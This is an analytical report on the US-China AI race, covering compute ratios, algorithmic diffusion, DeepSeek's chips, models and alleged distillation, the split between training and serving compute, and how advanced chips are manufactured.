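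Even a short delay in new algorithms reaching the follower adds to the leader's chip advantage. If algorithms improve threefold a year and every method reaches the follower six months late, the leader's algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient. With ten times the chips, the leader then has 17 times the effective compute. With a 12-month delay, it has 30 times. For a follower whose effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the six-month delay lengthens the lead by less than three months and the 12-month delay by a little over five. Secrecy lengthens the lead by less than the delay itself because the follower keeps adding chips while it waits.

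If the follower finds a more efficient algorithm first and keeps it secret, the follower gains the advantage. So far, Chinese companies have tended to publish more than American ones, which lets the leader use their discoveries. This may be ending, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary.

### Who discovers new algorithms

In arguing that a compute lead compounds, Anthropic assumes that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute. Its *2028* paper calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". If the important discoveries take little compute, a follower can make them itself.

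Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much computing power went into discovering 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers described their training in detail. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough information, Barnett added up the operations in all the reported experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

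Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 20 percent of its peak speed could repeat them in a little over two days. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these tests needed many chips at once, but only for a short time. The innovation that took the most computation, a method for predicting several tokens at a time, used 3.85 × 10^23 operations, which 1,000 H100s at the same utilisation could perform in about three weeks.

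Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed with strictly limited compute. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware for it.

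The study's main weakness is that it counts only published experiments. For every idea that worked, a laboratory may have tried dozens that did not, and some of the 36 needed expensive follow-up work to show that they worked at scale. The sample also leaves out the secret methods of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all the work on reasoning. Barnett acknowledges these gaps but adds that the study might instead overstate the computing power needed, since researchers who are short of chips run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner.

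China would lack the compute for these discoveries only if failed attempts were very numerous. If each success required 100 attempts that used equal amounts of compute, the most compute-intensive innovation on the list would take 100,000 H100s about three weeks. Those chips are under 6 percent of the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria counted in China. Barnett's conclusion that a rival state can make discoveries therefore still holds. The conclusion that controls would not slow it is less secure, because a leader with seven times the chips can test up to seven times as many ideas, and Barnett's data don't measure how many more of them succeed.

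Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes produced most of the progress. One was the transformer, which was among the innovations on Barnett's list that took the least compute to develop. The other was a better division of compute between model size and data, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws. The experiments behind it took about 2,600 times as many operations as the transformer. An earlier team had got that division wrong, partly because its models were too small. Gundlach and colleagues infer that some valuable methods look unimpressive in small tests, so a developer short of compute might discard them.

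Discovering better algorithms is also taking more computation. Barnett found that, excluding innovations that needed almost none, the operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. On that trend, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, which would exclude most university groups but not a large Chinese company. A country's research capacity would keep up if its compute grew about 2.5-fold a year.

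Until now, a follower has not had to discover everything itself. Of the 36 innovations, 24 came wholly or partly from the United States and six from China, five of them from DeepSeek. Barnett thinks the Chinese share is probably overstated, because developers tend to cite their own work. Most of the methods in DeepSeek-V3 came from public papers, many by researchers at American companies. If those companies publish less, Chinese developers will have to find more of their methods themselves, and the cost of doing so has more than doubled each year.

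## How followers with fewer chips have stayed close

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer, has very few chips by American standards. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, according to a leaked transcript summarised in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 900,000 H100 chips for research and training at the end of 2025, or 45 times as many. If a follower's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a ratio of 45 means a lag of 18 months. But CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro model only eight months behind, which corresponds to a ratio of about five. So DeepSeek has made up a roughly ninefold difference in some other way.

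The figure of 20,000 needs some caution. Software produced the transcript, nobody has published the audio, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, according to *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026). However, investors in the company told reporters that the transcript was genuine, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026).

### Four explanations and what they predict

The explanations for the short lag are compatible with each other, but they lead to different expectations about tighter chip controls.

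| Explanation | What happens if chip controls tighten |
|---|---|
| Followers have more good chips than the official picture suggests, because they stockpiled, smuggled or rented them | The lag grows, after a delay, as old chips wear out and other routes close |
| Followers have invented more efficient methods | The lag grows less than the compute ratio suggests, or even shrinks if scarcity spurs invention |
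| Followers copy the leader's published methods and its models' outputs | The lag changes little unless the leader also protects its methods and limits access to its models |
| New techniques are cheap at first | The lag is short just after a new technique appears and grows as leaders spend more on it |

### DeepSeek's chips and the $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek became famous for the low reported training cost of its V3 model, released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost at $5.576 million, the price of renting 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about eight weeks (2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each). The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

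The whole fleet cost far more. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and would spend another $944 million operating them. They believed the two companies shared around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and 10,000 older A100s.

| Chip | Estimated number | Legal position |
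|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | High-Flyer invested in them in 2021, before any controls |
| H800 | 10,000 | Nvidia designed it for the 2022 rules and could sell it to China until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Sales to China have needed a US licence since 2022 |
| H20 | Probably most of the other 30,000 | Nvidia designed it for the 2023 rules and could sell it to China until April 2025 |

If the last 30,000 chips were all H20s, which are much slower, the Hopper chips would come to about 25,000 H100e, close to the figure in the transcript. The V3 run used a fifth of the H800s, so it does not show that a newcomer with $6 million can train a leading model. Most of the chips behind V3 reached China before the relevant rule took effect.

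### What DeepSeek invented and how efficient it was

DeepSeek described its methods in unusual detail:

- V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion weights, but a routing step picks the 37 billion that are most useful for each token. DeepSeek found a way to spread the work evenly among the "experts" with little loss of quality.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses the notes a model keeps about the text it has already read. According to Patel and colleagues, this cuts the memory for those notes by about 93 percent.
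- Most of the training arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.
- A scheduling method called DualPipe lets chips calculate while they exchange data. This hides much of the delay from the H800's links, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with export rules.
- The model learns to predict more than one token ahead, which improves its performance.

DeepSeek's V3 is usually compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Almost all of this saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which Google had used in large models published years earlier. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*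 (2025) put V3's size into standard scaling formulas and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's figure is therefore believable and consistent with the known relation between compute and model size.

Llama was an easy model to beat on efficiency. V3 also roughly matched GPT-4o, which came out seven months earlier. If algorithms become four times as efficient each year, matching a model seven months later should take 2.2 times less compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether V3 beat that trend. Where figures exist, American companies look at least as economical as DeepSeek. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking appeared a month before DeepSeek's R1, cost much less to use, and beat it on the three benchmarks for which Google gave results. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, from August 2025, took 2.1 million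 chip-hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). DeepSeek was more efficient than Meta in late 2024, but there is no good evidence that it was more efficient than Google or OpenAI.

### R1 and the cheap start of a new technique

OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly on many tests. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's training compute out of its paper to hide how many chips it had. A later version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a first version and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Including the preparation of training data, the total was some 147,000 chip-hours, only 5 percent of what V3 took. DeepSeek had tested the approach on a smaller model with its old A100s.

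R1 was cheap because it started from V3 and because reasoning training was new. In the leaked transcript, Liang also describes research on reasoning as needing ideas and very few chips. Patel and colleagues predicted that matching a new capability would take longer again once the leaders learned to spend more on reasoning. DeepSeek's eight-month lag with V4 Pro fits that prediction, but it is only one case. CAISI also measured that lag across many tasks, whereas R1's four-month lag refers to one kind of model.

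### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes. The larger, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training took about 10^25 operations, by the standard estimate of six per active weight per token, which is three times as many as V3 took 16 months earlier. DeepSeek's largest training run has grown about 2.3-fold a year, while the leading American developers' total compute has grown about fourfold a year.

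DeepSeek put much of its effort into processing long texts more efficiently. On a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro uses 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor V3.2 and 10 percent as much memory for storing earlier text, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The smaller V4 Flash took about a quarter less training compute than V3, yet its base version beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. DeepSeek judged V4 Pro to be three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning, a shorter lag than CAISI found.

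These gains seem to have relied on recent chips. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and the type of chip that generates them leaves a pattern that survives in the published weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that both V4 models match Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which needs a licence for export to China. The method correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. It identifies only the type of chip that generated the starting numbers, which suggests but does not prove that the same chips did the rest of the training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also matches Blackwell, but the newest models from Alibaba and Z.ai with a readable pattern still match the older Hopper generation. CAISI put Z.ai only six months behind, so illicit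 access to the latest chips cannot fully explain the short lag.

DeepSeek released its latest model, V4.1 Flash, in September 2026, and an October update cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 to 1.3 yuan. The model activates about 8 billion weights to process input and 16 billion to generate output, which suits coding, where a model processes far more text than it generates. The update brought no clear gain in general reasoning, and the model's nearest competitors are the American companies' small models, according to 虎嗅网's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the model also invents facts more often than its proprietary rivals.

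### What distillation transfers

To copy a rival's model by distillation, a company sends it many thousands of prompts, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to predict them token by token. The company's model learns worked solutions, coding habits and the features of a good answer. The company does not get the rival's weights, training data or methods, and its model learns little about subjects the prompts did not cover.

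A developer can train a new model more effectively on the outputs of a model it owns than on those of a rival's. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match the probabilities the specialist models assigned to every possible next token. A company copying a rival usually sees only the tokens the rival's model chose, so its own model learns less from each answer.

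Copying a model's abilities through distillation takes little compute. DeepSeek distilled reasoning from an R1 model into V3 during a final training stage that took 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2 percent. It also turned much smaller ordinary models into reasoning models by training them on R1's outputs, using only 800,000 examples. When a follower copies a rival's model, the rival's chips generate the answers. But the follower must already have a capable model to train, and building that model takes most of the compute. Anthropic therefore argues that tighter chip controls would also hamper distillation, although it does not estimate the minimum compute a copier needs.

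Distillation can help a follower surpass its teacher on some tasks. Where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, the follower can discard the teacher's mistakes, combine several teachers, and improve its model further by trial and error, though this last step requires chips of its own. A follower cannot copy a capability that no model has yet, and it cannot start copying a new model until the leader lets outsiders use it, so keeping a model private for six months delays copying by six months.

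### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest its models' answers on a large scale, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also condemned it. As evidence that Chinese developers rely on distillation, Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it a "back door" at the core of their business, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves companies from building their own data. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models.

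The models themselves provide weaker evidence. When *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested R1 with a prompt designed to trip it up, R1's response named OpenAI as its developer. This could be a trace of deliberate copying or an accidental result of training on the web, which is full of ChatGPT-generated text. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models but denies including them on purpose.

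Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, lists Chinese dependence on distillation as one of seven unfounded assumptions in Anthropic's paper. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), Ding doubts that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books should be complaining about distillation. Ding also recommends an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, which argues that Anthropic defines improper distillation so broadly that rules based on its definition could harm American AI developers. Training on another model's outputs is routine, so a careless ban could easily catch legitimate work.

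These replies address who is complaining and what the law should do, so they do not show that Chinese developers could have stayed as close without distillation. Anthropic does not show that they could not have, since it never estimates how many months distillation takes off their lag. One way to find out would be to compare Chinese models' progress before and after an American company cut off the suspect accounts.

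### Whether scarcity makes engineers more inventive

Critics of the controls, among them John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, argue that chip shortages push Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek's choices offer some support for this. Its engineers worked hardest on memory use and on the slow links between chips that the export rules directly caused. Liang told investors that big companies can solve problems by adding resources, while DeepSeek puts cost efficiency first, according to 凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026).

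DeepSeek's habit of economising predates the controls, however. High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s freely in 2021, but its engineers still chose a cheaper way to connect them. The cluster had 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's own design, cost about half as much to build and used less than 60 percent of the power, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024).

Companies with many chips also have strong reasons to save compute. A method that cut OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill by a tenth would have saved it $1.6 billion, far more than DeepSeek could gain from the same method. Patel and colleagues report that American laboratories were training with 8-bit numbers well before V3. No laboratory has as much compute as its researchers want, and more chips allow more experiments, as Anthropic argues.

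A shortage of chips probably affects what engineers work on more than how inventive they are. If export controls leave a company with a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have, the shortage helps it overall only if its methods become more than five times as efficient as they would have been. The company must also keep those methods to itself, because it gains no ground if its rivals use them too. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy any improvement almost immediately.

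The critics' weaker claim, that export controls cannot stop progress, is better supported. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* draws that conclusion from DeepSeek's V3 model, and nothing in the company's later record contradicts it.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese executives describe the chip shortage as a handicap. In 2024, Liang said that money had never been an obstacle for DeepSeek and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In the 2026 transcript, he blames the gap with the United States on resources rather than talent. He also believes that larger models will keep getting better, and says that DeepSeek's chips do not allow it to train models bigger than its present ones. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge".

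Liang told investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and had a twentieth of the compute. These figures are consistent, since a twentyfold ratio gives a lead of about 14 months at 12-fold annual growth. But his estimate of the lag is much longer than the one in DeepSeek's own paper, and longer than that of Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of another Chinese AI company. Lee put Anthropic only six months ahead of Chinese open models in November, according to a headline in 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*. Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. He also told them he hoped to cut the gap to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the Americans' compute.

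DeepSeek has since acted as though its main shortage were chips. It raised nearly $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* (2026). Global Times reported in *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) that computing power was the main priority for the money and that DeepSeek is building a large data center in Inner Mongolia.

DeepSeek also plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It has already published software for running its models on them. Liang told investors that software for Chinese chips was no longer a problem and that the bottleneck was how many chips the factories could make. 虎嗅网 is less confident about training, because a cluster of 10,000 or more chips loses time to communication and breakdowns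 that a small one avoids. It reports that DeepSeek calls the plan its biggest gamble. Training could begin at the end of 2026, with no results before 2027. If V5 trails the frontier by no more than V4 did, American chips will look much less necessary to Chinese developers.

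## Training compute and deployment compute

DeepSeek's short lag is a measure of the quality of its best model, not of how many copies China can run. Training a model takes the same amount of compute whether ten people use it or a billion, but running it takes more chips as the number of users grows. A country can therefore have models nearly as good as the leader's but too few chips to use them as widely.

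### How the two jobs use chips

In pretraining, a model processes a large batch of text at once. A chip can read a weight from memory and use it for thousands of calculations, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast training runs. After each batch, the chips combine their corrections to the weights, so a run on tens of thousands of chips needs fast links between them.

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the chip must read every active weight again for each token. Suppose a model has 100 billion active weights of one byte each and runs on a Blackwell chip, which reads 8 terabytes and performs about 5 × 10^15 operations a second. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.04 milliseconds. With a single user, the processor would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. An operator can use the idle time by serving about 300 users together,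 so that each reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. But the chip must also store and reread the text of every conversation, and long conversations soon fill its memory.

Deployment depends more than training does on the speed and size of a chip's memory, so a chip with slow arithmetic, such as the H20, can still serve users well. It depends less on links between distant chips, since each small group of chips can handle its own users' requests.

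Reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, involves both running a model and training it. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computation. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in this stage, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. A developer can also generate the attempts on scattered chips and send the results to a central cluster, so chips installed to serve customers can also be used for training.

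Long reasoning also blurs the distinction between training and deployment compute, because a reasoning model's performance depends partly on how much deployment compute its owner can use for each question.

### Heim's argument about total compute

In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary for the American policy research institute RAND, Lennart Heim argues for looking at total compute. He compares AI compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can make the same flagship product as a rival with ten, but in smaller numbers, at a higher unit cost and with little room to experiment. Similarly, a country with less compute can train a leading model if it gives that model priority, but it will support fewer leading companies, train fewer models at once and serve fewer users.

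Heim's chart gives the United States 77 percent of the world's compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4. In the text, Heim rounds this up to "roughly 10 times" and concludes that America can employ proportionally more AI workers in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research.

Estimates of individual training runs support the claim that one run takes a small share of a country's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, in one of the largest runs of its time, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That is 0.5 to 2.5 percent of a year's compute from the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that Zakaria counted inside China. Training DeepSeek's V4 Pro would take less than 0.1 percent if the chips ran at 20 percent of their peak speed.

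At OpenAI, however, final training runs took only about a tenth of research compute in 2024. A country that had to do its own experiments on that scale would need 5 to 25 percent of its yearly compute to produce a model like GPT-4.5. That would leave enough compute for one national project, but not for several competing companies. Heim's argument is therefore strongest for a follower that can learn from the leader's results.

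Heim also expects chip controls to hurt China more as training runs grow. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, with more power and more complicated engineering. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and China's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the share of that stock that one run uses rises 1.6-fold each year. A share that starts at 2.5 percent would pass 10 percent in three years, and by then the experiments behind the run would need all the chips in the country.

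### Whether China matched American models

Heim predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. The forecast was right about some benchmarks but not about overall ability, since the best American model was still clearly ahead on Epoch AI's index in December 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at web development in July 2026 but not at hacking, and a later report put the Chinese lag at up to nine months.

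This counts somewhat against the factory comparison. If a leading model needed only one affordable training run, China, with 1.8 million H100e, should have closed the gap by now. But its chips are spread across many companies, and DeepSeek has only about 20,000 of them. The main limit on a Chinese developer may be its own supply of chips for experiments rather than the nation's capacity for a final run. If so, total compute affects the quality of the best model more than Heim allows.

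The prediction about deployment has been more accurate. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more than 800,000 H100e to serve its users, roughly twice the 431,000 that Corvino estimated all of China needed to serve its users. But Corvino's figure is based on what Chinese users request, so it could reflect weaker demand as well as a shortage of chips.

### Two states with the same model

Suppose two states hold identical weights, either because a developer published them or because one state stole them. The first has 10 million H100e and the second has 1 million.

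A single copy is equally capable in both states. It has the same knowledge, makes the same mistakes and runs at the same speed on the same type of chip. Both states can therefore do anything that takes only a few copies, such as getting advice on a weapon design. Their results may differ on very hard problems, where the first state has enough computing power to let each copy reason for much longer.

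In research, the first state can run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments. Under the two parallelisation penalties used earlier, its algorithms would improve 2.5 to 5 times as fast as the second state's. By the time they were three times as efficient as they are now, they would be about twice as efficient as the second state's. The first state's newest model would also be better, unless the second state could steal again. The ability to train a top model determines whether a state can compete at all, because no number of copies makes up for a model that cannot do the research. If both states have such a model, the one that can run more copies and experiments pulls ahead.

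The economic gap would probably be smaller than tenfold. Each state would give its copies the most valuable tasks first, so the tasks the second state left undone would be the less valuable ones. Many tasks also need laboratories, machines or people to act on the results, and more AI chips do not supply those. If the value of AI work grew with the square root of the number of copies, the first state would gain about 3.2 times as much as the second.

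Extra copies are useful only while people want more AI work than existing chips can do, as they did in 2026. Rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute at significantly higher prices than it pays under long contracts, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *Anthropic, Amended*.

The gap between the United States and China is wider per worker than in national totals. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. The customs-based shares of 72 and 10 percent would put about 1.4 billion in the United States and 200 million in China. That is around eight agents for every American worker and one for every four Chinese workers, although American data centers also serve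 customers abroad.

The number of chips matters little for a single cyberattack. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Either state could pay that price for almost any target.

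With ten times the chips, the first state could search ten times as many programs for flaws, attack more networks at once and check more of its own software before the second state got to it. But a repair protects people only once they install it, and more chips would not make the first state's citizens do that any faster. The Firefox attacks exploited the delay between a repair's release and its installation.

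### The reserve in customer service

In a crisis, a developer could stop or limit its service to customers and use the chips that run it for research instead, both to run automated researchers and to test their ideas. The table shows how OpenAI divided its spending on compute.

| Year | Research and training | Serving users | Share serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
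| 2025 | $7.9–8.8 billion | $7.5–8.4 billion | 46–52% |
| 2026, projected | $35.9 billion | $14.1 billion | 28% |

The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI, which relied on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, including a forecast for the last quarter, and on a guess that OpenAI had spread its research costs over two years. For 2025, the total is the $16.3 billion cloud bill. The lower figure for serving users is the cost of revenue that TechSpot reported from OpenAI's accounts, and it may include costs other than compute. The higher figure comes from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The last row combines OpenAI's plan to spend about $50 billion on compute with Sacra's projection of inference costs, and the two may rest on different assumptions.

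Applying these shares to OpenAI's chips gives a reserve of about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and more than 800,000 a year later, nearly as much as OpenAI was using for research. Under the 2026 projections, moving the whole reserve to research would increase research compute by only about 40 percent. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on deployment in the first half of 2026, so the same move could have increased its research compute by at most about half.

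A developer can redirect only some of the chips that run its models. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models for its own customers on a fleet that may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's, and Epoch AI notes that developers may have no operational control over such chips. OpenAI's compute totals probably exclude these chips. Anthropic's totals include similar chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which made up roughly 10 percent of its compute in 2025, so Anthropic can redirect less compute than its deployment share suggests.

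The remaining chips could run AI systems that do research with almost no changes, since that is also deployment, and they could generate attempts for reinforcement learning. They would be less useful for one giant pretraining run, because they may be of several types and spread across many sites. Anthropic has already addressed part of this problem by spending years building software that assigns jobs to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

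A developer that moves chips from serving users to training loses revenue. From August to December 2025, OpenAI earned $6 billion and spent $4 billion on compute to serve its users, according to Epoch AI. Stopping all service would have cost it $1.2 billion in revenue a month and freed chips that cost $0.8 billion a month. Renting more chips would have been cheaper, if they were available. The chips that serve users are therefore most valuable as a reserve in a short contest, when a developer cannot get new ones in time.

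Anthropic would lose more revenue than OpenAI for each dollar of compute it took away from serving customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If no more than a third of that compute served customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in at least six dollars of revenue, compared with $1.50 at OpenAI.

Anthropic could probably stop serving customers for a few months, but if it stopped for a year, investors or a government would have to pay for its chips. It expected to pay $69.8 billion under its compute and infrastructure commitments in the year from October 2026, about as much as it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic and SpaceX can also each end their contracts on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027.

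A partial shift would be much cheaper. OpenAI has around a billion users, but businesses supply more than half of its revenue, according to Sacra. It could limit free use, slow free users' answers or give them a smaller model and keep most of its revenue. It is unclear how many chips this would release, because OpenAI does not publish the share of its compute that serves free users.

Followers can also move chips from serving to training, and they may gain proportionally more by doing so. On Corvino's figures, China would have 4.4 times as much training compute if the state moved all the serving chips to training, while OpenAI could only have doubled its own at the end of 2025. The comparison is loose, because Corvino's figure includes surveillance and recommendation systems that the Chinese government and companies might refuse to switch off. Still, if both sides moved their serving chips,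 the American lead in research compute could shrink.

The reserve would also complicate an agreement to slow AI development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers move chips from research to other uses. In their example, research on more capable models falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, and serving customers takes 51 percent. A company that broke the agreement could return to 66 percent and more than triple its research compute without buying a chip. Dean and Larsen want companies to log the chip-hours and purpose of every job, and they argue that strong audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

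## Why advanced chip production is slow to copy

A developer can move its chips from serving customers to research within days, but getting more chips takes much longer. A country that cannot buy foreign AI chips has to make its own, and a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States control the hardest production steps.

### From design to server

Production begins with a design that sets out where billions of transistors go and how they connect. The Chinese companies Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren all design AI chips. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that DeepSeek's researchers concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100.

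A chip factory, or fab, then builds the circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer. Lithography machines project the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) reports that shipping one machine takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Chip makers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have bought EUV machines, but the US government has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to block sales to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

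Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer and deposit thin films of metal and insulator. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times. The main suppliers of these machines include Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China also has its own suppliers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei created one of them, SiCarrier, to copy foreign tools, though Huawei denies any affiliation. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes lithography as the one part of chipmaking that China has never managed to replace. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors, while Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker.

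An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked thin dies of DRAM memory. SK Hynix of South Korea took half of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). China's largest memory maker, CXMT, earns 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue but has only just begun to make advanced HBM.

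In the finished package, the processor and its memory sit side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two processor dies with eight stacks of memory. TSMC leads in packaging too, but it is a relative strength of China's, as Epoch AI explains in a 2026 study of Huawei's plans. Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Finally, manufacturers mount the finished chips in racks with power, cooling and networks. Chinese companies can do this as well, but it is difficult, and Nvidia had trouble making even its 72-chip Blackwell racks.

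### How older machines make 7-nanometre chips

A name such as "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of chips, not the size of any part of them. China's fabs print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength of 193 nanometres is 14 times that of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Even with water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, DUV machines cannot print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart in one exposure, but the finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are about 40 nanometres apart.

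A fab can get around this by printing every second line and then printing the others in the gaps. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with this technique, called multi-patterning. Patel and colleagues say that an older ASML scanner can make such chips in China too, and probably finer ones, if someone is willing to cover the cost of slower production and lower yield.

If a layer needs two exposures, a machine can finish only half as many wafers, and if it needs four, only a quarter. Each exposure also needs its own etching and deposition. Yield, the share of chips that work, falls because every pattern must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. If a process has 30 extra steps and each ruins 1 percent of the chips, the fab loses 26 percent of its output. SMIC's reported yields on 7-nanometre chips were below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, according to a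 July 2025 Epoch AI article.

AI chips suffer most because they are large. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, the share of dies with an area A that have no defect is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a 70 percent yield, only 12 percent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work. This probably explains why the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the older 910C had two of about 665. At the same defect density, the smaller size raises the yield from 18 to 35 percent and more than triples the number of good dies per wafer, but it also makes the chip slower.

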